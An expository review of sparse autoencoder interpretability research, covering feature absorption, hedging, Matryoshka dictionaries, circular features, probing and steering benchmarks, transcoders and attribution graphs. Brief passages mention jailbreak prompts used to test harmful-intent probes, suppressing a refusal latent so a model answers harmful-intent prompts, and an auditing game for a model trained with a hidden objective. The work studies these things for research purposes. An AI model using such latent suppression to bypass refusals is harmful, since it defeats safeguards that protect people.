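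"A is for Absorption" counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main latents for its letter were inactive, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. This test misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. The paper still found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser dictionaries. The test stops working after layer 17 because attention has moved the information about the letter to another position.

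A label based on a latent's strongest activations does not reveal such gaps. Chanin and colleagues worry that latents meant to detect bias or deception could fail on cases that seem arbitrary. Finding these failures requires labelled examples, which are much harder to collect for deception than for spelling.

### Splitting, composition and the search for basic units

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary had one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the feature.

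The sparsity objective favours splitting for the same reason it favours absorption. If a dictionary has latents for commas, full stops and question marks, a general punctuation latent adds an active latent to each of these tokens without improving the reconstruction. Once the specific latents cover every case, the general one can disappear. Its direction then remains only as part of each specific latent's decoder column, even though the model may use "punctuation" as a single feature.

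Sparsity can also favour merging independent features, which is called composition. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one must be active. Composition needs a large dictionary, though, since ten colours and ten shapes take 100 latents instead of 20.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be divided further. It compares eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

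One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Latents without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. Those with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

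Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be divided further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder represented each column as a sum of about four of its 2,304 directions. The latent for "Einstein" split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

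We would expect the capital E if the "Einstein" latent had absorbed a spelling feature. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the columns, and it was also trained for sparsity, so its parts may be compositions too. The experiments show that the larger dictionary's latents aren't basic units, but they don't establish what the basic units are. It is also doubtful that there is a unique set of units, since training runs with different random seeds don't all produce the same latents. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

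### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption introduces a different distortion, in which a latent's direction mixes features that occur together. Suppose again that two features have perpendicular directions a and b, but that 30 per cent of tokens contain only the first feature and 10 per cent contain both. The dictionary has a single latent, which reads and writes the same direction. If that direction is a, the reconstruction misses b on 10 per cent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.10. Turning the direction about 17 degrees towards b lowers the average to 0.07, because the error rises slightly on tokens with only the first feature but falls by more on tokens with both.

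Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging*. It resembles the earlier example in which a limit of one active latent per text favoured mixing two features, but here the constraint is the total number of latents. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent is active on the same tokens as a pure one.

Absorption requires one feature to imply, or nearly imply, another, whereas hedging requires only a correlation. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. When the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented hedging in the toy model, because a mixed latent would have been active on extra tokens. Giving the dictionary a second latent also prevented hedging when the features were correlated without one implying the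 other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, their decoder columns should have moved more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. This happened at every width they tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets.

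Even dictionaries with millions of latents seem to miss features, so there is probably some hedging in every dictionary. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both.

### Matryoshka autoencoders and later remedies

A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors, plus the usual auxiliary term for dead latents.

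In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one. If the general latent is active on "short", the small dictionary misses only b, and the squared error is 1. If absorption has made the general latent inactive on "short", the dictionary misses both features, and the error is 2. Since "short" makes up 1 per cent of tokens, absorption adds 0.01 to the average error, which outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless that penalty is large.

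The results support this argument. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three, and its decoder columns were less similar to one another, which suggests less composition. Explained variance fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but these are the two measures that failed Chanin's later audit, so the absorption results are better evidence.

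The method assumes that features can be ordered from general to specific, and that the general ones reduce reconstruction error enough to be included in a small dictionary. This assumption fits "punctuation" and "comma". But a general feature that is rare may be left out of the small dictionaries, and the nested losses don't prevent absorption between two latents that are first included at the same dictionary size. Some features, such as colour and shape, also have no natural order.

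The small inner dictionaries also hedge because they are narrow. In the "short" example, the general latent in the smallest dictionary would tilt towards b. *Feature Hedging* notes that hedging adds some of the specific feature to what the general latent reads, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, giving the inner reconstruction a quarter of the weight of the outer one produced nearly perfect latents.

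On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved probing and reduced splitting compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries, and the absorption score remained good. They don't expect one set of weights to work for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often each pair of features occurs together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested losses also don't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

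In 2026, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues reported that encoders that choose latents one at a time did not reduce absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to learn the hierarchy between features, and measures absorption and splitting with the same first-letter tasks as the earlier work. Researchers have greatly reduced absorption for spelling, but it is less clear how far this carries over to abstract features, for which nobody has a complete list of correct answers.

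### Features that are not single directions

Better training can't give every feature its own latent if some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a group of dimensions as one feature if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift can separate it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and breeds of dog might be parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position always restricts its vertical position.

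Two latents at right angles can't describe a whole circle, because latent values are never negative. Even the points they can reach usually require both to be active. Sparsity favours many latents spaced around the circle, with one active at a time. With seven evenly spaced latents, the largest squared error on a circle of radius one is about 0.19, and with twenty it is about 0.02. A larger dictionary can therefore divide the circle more finely, and no particular number of latents is correct.

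Engels and colleagues used this pattern to search for circles. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes of the reconstructions. They found the day and month circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B mentioned earlier, and a circle in GPT-2 for the years of the twentieth century. All three GPT-2 circles ranked among the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility. But few of the other high-ranking groups were interpretable, so it is unclear how common such features are.

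They also tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 had the same kind of circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the task.

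Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines at a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters a line already contains. They found that the model represents this count along a curve in a few dimensions, and that families of sparse features divide the curve into ranges. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. They supported this account with causal interventions. A list of the separate features would show roughly where the count falls on the curve, but the twisting is only visible if we treat the features as parts of one curve.

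It is disputed whether the circle for days of the week is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. But phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion. Clock times moved the representation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle,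 taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

Moving the representation steadily around the weekday circle at layer 2 changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the days formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shifts that context causes in all seven. This is good evidence against the weekday circle representing continuous time. It is weaker evidence about character counts, which have many more possible values, and Gupta and colleagues caution that days may be unusually likely to look discrete.

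Circles may also arise from simpler features. Gupta and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues, who showed that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. For example, seven features, one per day, could form a ring if neighbouring days appear in similar contexts and so get similar directions. Seven latents would then describe the day correctly, and the circle would only show how their directions are related. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can arrange such concepts in a circle without using the circle to compute, and who report that Llama uses base-10 addition for these problems.

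The interventions by Engels and colleagues don't settle this. They moved the representation from one day to another, and changing which of seven separate features is present could have the same effect. Either way, researchers should study latents with similar directions together before treating each one as a separate feature.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the part of the activations that dictionaries leave unexplained has a simple structure. For dictionaries on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from activations to the autoencoder's error and tested it on new tokens. The map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. A linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance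 in the error's squared length.

Missing latents would produce this kind of result. If a feature has a direction but no latent, the error contains that direction in proportion to the feature's value, and a linear map can partly recover it. This linear part shrinks as dictionaries grow and learn more features. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at fixed L0. If the trend continues, wider dictionaries will keep learning missing features but will never remove the nonlinear part. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

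Nobody has established what the nonlinear part consists of. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the nonlinear part was harder to reconstruct than the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues had suggested that some of the activation may be dense, like random noise, and so have no sparse description.

Even if the reconstruction error is noise, it affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues left out either part of the error, the model's prediction loss rose in proportion to that part's size. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction did more damage than a random change of the same size. Later studies found no such gap when they instead compared the replacement with a change in the direction from one real activation to another. The errors are therefore about as harmful as other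 changes that resemble real activations, and they looked worse in the earlier work because random changes do less damage.

Searching for better latent values on each input reduced the nonlinear part only slightly. Predicting it from the reconstructions of earlier components reduced it more, which suggests that some of it comes from structure that dictionaries can capture elsewhere in the model.

Many experiments avoid the damage by adding the error back to the reconstruction, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until the researcher edits a latent. *A is for Absorption* did this in its spelling tests. This is a sensible way to measure what one latent does, but some of the information the model uses then passes through the error term, which the dictionary doesn't explain.

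## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods in practical use

A sparse autoencoder could be useful even if its latents don't match the model's own features. Researchers might use latents to detect a concept in a text, steer what a model writes, or discover what a model has learned. In 2025, several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detection and steering, and the simpler methods usually performed better. Later work has narrowed the gap in steering, and some researchers argue that sparse autoencoders are better used for discovery.

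### Detecting concepts with probes

Linear probes are the usual way to detect a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations on the last token.

They then ranked the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries by how much their average values differed between "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this method with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers fitted directly to the activations.

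The encoder computes the latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information about the text that the activations lack. They might still help, most of all when labels are scarce, because a probe on 16 latents has to learn only 16 weights. A linear probe on the activations has to learn 3,584, which gives it more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. But researchers also have to choose the 16 latents using the same few labels.

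Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data and applies it to separate test data. They ran the simulation with and without autoencoder probes among the options and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. The practitioner picked autoencoder probes for up to 40 tasks, but having them available never meaningfully improved the average score. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, validation data became unreliable, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly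 with logistic regression, and the autoencoder probe did worse on average.

Eight tasks tested the probes on a different kind of text from their training data, such as translations. Autoencoder probes often performed worse than logistic regression on these tasks. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

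Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. They took each latent's maximum over the tokens in a text and, as a baseline, did the same for each entry of the activation vector. This baseline is weak because individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, taking the maximum raised the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes performed best from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they added to the comparison an activation probe that learned which tokens to focus on.

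Newer autoencoder designs have made little difference. Probing improved slightly across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' summary, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. In 2026, Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues wrote that improved designs, including theirs, had addressed the study's objections, but their own gains on the study's datasets were marginal.

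In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on different datasets, with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that the training data didn't contain. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

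Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single latent could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. Those 20 worked on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, so using too few latents can't fully explain the result. The autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. Fine-tuning it on chat data closed only about half the gap.

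### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from automated labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned from 144 generated examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. The detection test also included misleading texts, which used a related word in a different sense.

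The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

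| Method | What it does | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model about the concept, or tells the model to include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
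| Latent chosen by its label | Uses the latent that the concept came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen from examples | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

Choosing latents from examples closed most of the detection gap, so the poor result for labelled latents was largely due to the labels. Wu and colleagues note that automated labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But counting words did almost as well as the best latent, so the generated texts may have made detection too easy.

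The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the labelled latents. The earlier example, with "cat" stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), shows one way a direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly. The direction that reads "cat" without interference is (1, −1), but adding it to the activation raises "cat" by 2 and also lowers "happy" by 1. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem by reading with the encoder and steering with the decoder, but a latent that detects a concept may still have little effect on the model's output.

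### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, blamed part of the poor steering result on how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. They gave each latent one score for how well it describes the input and another for its effect on the output. Few latents in Gemma 2 scored highly on both. When they kept only latents with high output scores, autoencoders became the best activation-editing method at layer 31 of the 9B model. At layer 20, autoencoders reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score.

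Feature splitting may also make it harder to choose which latents to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer it. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe's had comparable effects, so including the split-off neighbours of a chosen latent can improve steering.

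Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. To steer, they fixed the latent at a constant value on every token, using 20 responses per setting to choose the value for each pair.

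On Gemma 2 9B, the latents for several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in Wu and colleagues' AxBench results. LoRA scored about 0.6 there and latents less than 0.2, so this is roughly a threefold improvement for latents. Prompting still did better. The claim in the paper's full title, that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", is stronger than the claim in its abstract, that they come close to LoRA.

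Even the weaker claim depends on comparing scores from different sets of concepts. AxBench fixed its list of concepts before testing, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that their latents matched best and took the LoRA score from AxBench's list. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. But easier concepts don't fully explain why latents nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept. The output score contributed little, so most of the improvement probably came from matching latents to better labels. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

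Some of the successful answers were also odd. With an "alcohol" latent fixed at a high value, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of controlled damage and don't recommend it for deployed products.

Choosing a latent from its description remains difficult. Shi and colleagues describe a test from Anthropic in May 2026 in which a language model had to pick, from groups of three to five similar latents, the one that would steer a prompt. The latents came from cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several layers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each latent most, and 0.355 when it also saw which tokens and later latents each one promoted.

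### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, that these comparisons test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. In detection and steering, researchers choose a concept before they start. Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that researchers would not have thought to look for.

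One of their examples is hypothesis generation. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted a headline's engagement, and labelled them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word patterns or prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses more helpful.

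Their other main example comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude completes rhymes. After the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active before it began the next line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. Here too, the researchers didn't need to specify the concepts beforehand.

Errors do less harm in discovery because researchers can check a hypothesis without the latent that suggested it. If a latent doesn't activate on half of the headlines about protests, researchers can label all the headlines directly and measure engagement again. This check can remove false discoveries, but it can't reveal a concept that the dictionary lacks or that absorption hid.

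The headline result is also weak evidence about the model's own features. It shows that latents are useful summaries of text, but a concept can predict clicks without the model using it to compute anything. The rhyming example is better evidence because the researchers intervened on the model.

Logistic regression could also make some discoveries that had seemed to need a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing by responding to punctuation. The AI-written texts in the dataset usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary logistic regression probe, run on other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Another latent, which detected ungrammatical sentences, exposed errors in a well-known grammar dataset, where the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent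 of the labels. Logistic regression found the same problem.

The grammar latent's one advantage was that it classified the mislabeled sentences considerably more accurately than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Grammar is a known concept, so this result doesn't fit a simple division between known and unknown concepts.

Whether labelled data are available may matter more than whether the concept is known. Shi and colleagues describe SHIFT, an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts where gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the labels of the latents the classifier relied on and removed the latents irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent in Pythia 70M, and from 18.2 to 50.0 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the same number of random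 latents made almost no difference. The person knew that gender was the problem but had no examples that separated it from profession, so an ordinary probe for gender would have been hard to train.

Sam Marks, who led that work, attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He expects a larger share to come from cases like SHIFT, where researchers know what to look for but lack data that isolates it. These cases may be rare, since researchers can often collect or generate such data. Marks also acknowledges that deleting gendered words does well on the same task, so the task is a weaker demonstration of SHIFT than it first appeared.

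### How laboratories use sparse autoencoders

After the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would deprioritize research on improving sparse autoencoders. They described the probing result as disheartening but not decisive by itself. They also cited the results from Wu and Kantamneni, a failed attempt to use latents to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the small number of convincing successes. They still expected autoencoders to help with debugging. For instance, they had used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

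Google DeepMind continued with the method and released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 collection later the same year. But in December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader change in the team's aims, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where it could measure progress on current models. As an example, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

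Anthropic has continued to publish work based on latents. Its researchers studied what fine-tuning changes by training crosscoders jointly on a model and its fine-tuned version, then looking for latents specific to one of them. According to Shi and colleagues, some of these differences came from the crosscoder's training objective, though a crosscoder trained with a revised objective still isolated the expected change in behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1 per cent of them when the prompt expressed harmful intent. Suppressing one refusal latent raised this to 93 per cent. Anthropic reported no systematic test of what else the change affected.

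Latents also helped Anthropic's researchers in an auditing game, where teams looked for a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative, so the game was weaker evidence for autoencoders than it had seemed. The Qwen team also used a latent to debug the unexpected switch to Chinese described earlier.

Newer methods can describe activations in words without a dictionary. The J-lens, which a team including Wes Gurnee introduced in 2026, estimates how small changes at one layer affect the final layer on average. Applying this average effect and then the unembedding to an activation gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to promote. The list is a more limited description than a sentence, and it depends on a linear approximation. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues used the J-lens to improve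 a sparse autoencoder by keeping only the directions with the most influence on the final layer.

These cases suggest that laboratories now treat sparse autoencoders as one tool among several. The cases don't show how often laboratories use them, because published examples tend to be successes and much auditing is private.

### What task performance shows about a latent

When a linear probe beats every latent, the dictionary may have missed one of the model's features. Or the model may represent a concept like harmful intent as a mixture of many features, in which case no single latent should match it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, every concept was a feature, so the shortfall was due to the autoencoders.

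Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might lose such a comparison, because depending on only a few concepts doesn't necessarily help a classifier generalise. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concepts. Probes on the reconstruction did poorly too, which supports this reply because they weren't limited to a few latents.

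Steering can also fail when the latent is right. Shi and colleagues describe an attempt to erase concepts from an image generator by multiplying latents by negative numbers, which damaged many of the images. Using the same latents only to find the affected parts of the image, then replacing those parts, reduced the share of damaged images from 57 to 16.3 per cent. The latents had found the concept, and much of the damage came from the size of the intervention.

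Success is also ambiguous. A good detection score is weak evidence that a direction is right, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with random decoders. Steering is stronger evidence because it shows that the direction affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and suggest that successful steering confirms a latent's true label.

But a mixed direction can pass a steering test too. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular feature directions of length one, and a latent writes 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂. Setting the latent to 10 adds 8 units of the first feature and 6 of the second. A judge who looks only for the first concept will give the latent the top score. AxBench would lower the score if the second feature made the answer less fluent or less relevant, but it doesn't check for other concepts. To detect the mixture, researchers would have to measure the latent's effects on concepts it shouldn't affect.

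A latent can fail to detect a feature even when its decoder direction matches that feature. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Bal used synthetic data with known features and found such latents, which stayed inactive whenever the matching feature was present.

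## Why knowing the features does not give the computation

Even if a sparse autoencoder found every feature that an MLP layer receives, with the right directions and values, we still wouldn't know what the layer does with them. For example, suppose two features, "French" and "question", are each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(French + question − 1) is active only when both are present, while one that computes ReLU(French + question) is active when either is. Two models that differ only in this neuron have identical activations before the layer, so a dictionary trained on those activations would be the same for both.

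Training a second dictionary after the layer only partly solves the problem. If every French text in the sample is a question and every question is in French, both neurons are active on the same texts. We can determine how each would respond to a statement in French only from the weights.

This is a good reason to study computation as well as activations. It doesn't yet show that researchers have to decompose the weights, because they could instead train a simpler network to imitate each layer.

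### Transcoders

In a real model, a latent before an MLP layer usually affects a latent after it through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The size of the effect therefore varies from text to text. Adding "French" to the first neuron's input raises its output by 1 if "question" is present and doesn't change it otherwise.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on one text in which a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but doesn't explain what the model does on any particular text.

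Their solution is the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored in detail. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x, instead of reconstructing x:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − predicted output‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Each latent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. If the transcoder imitates the layer well, its latents can take the place of the layer's neurons, and the effect of one latent on a later one becomes simple. Let latent i have the value zᵢ and write the direction dᵢ, and let latent j in a later layer read the direction eⱼ. The stream is a sum of everything written to it, including zᵢdᵢ, so latent i contributes

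zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of latent j at the same token position, if we treat the normalisation scale as fixed. The value zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights. With dᵢ = (2, 1) and eⱼ = (0.5, −0.4), the dot product is 0.6. The contribution is 1.8 on a text where zᵢ is 3, and 3.0 on a text where zᵢ is 5.

This formula covers only the direct route. Latent i can also act through intermediate latents, or through attention heads that carry its output to other positions. For a head, the contribution is the attention weight times another dot product that involves the head's output-value matrix.

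In the same way, the dot product of a latent's reading direction with each token embedding shows which tokens activate the latent directly. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what another latent did without looking at any text that activated it. They traced it back to latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations with several references. The texts that most strongly activated it confirmed this guess.

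Transcoders don't seem to lose much interpretability or accuracy compared with sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable. On three models, Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders also preserved predictions at least as well as sparse autoencoders with the same L0, although they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

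### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the approach to whole models at Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

predicted output of layer l = W₁→ₗ z₁ + W₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ zₗ

Here z₁ is the list of latent values at layer 1, and W₁→ₗ contains the directions those latents write to layer l. Letting latents write directly to later layers shortens explanations. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1.

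The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. When it replaced all the MLP layers at once, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token in about half of these cases can't explain a particular answer by itself.

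Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt. They add each layer's prediction error back as a constant, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

With these parts frozen, each latent's input is an exact sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and errors. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts of the graph that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20 per cent.

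The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One latent responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other latents promote answers near 92. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit was wrong. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but would produce 92 rather than 91 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

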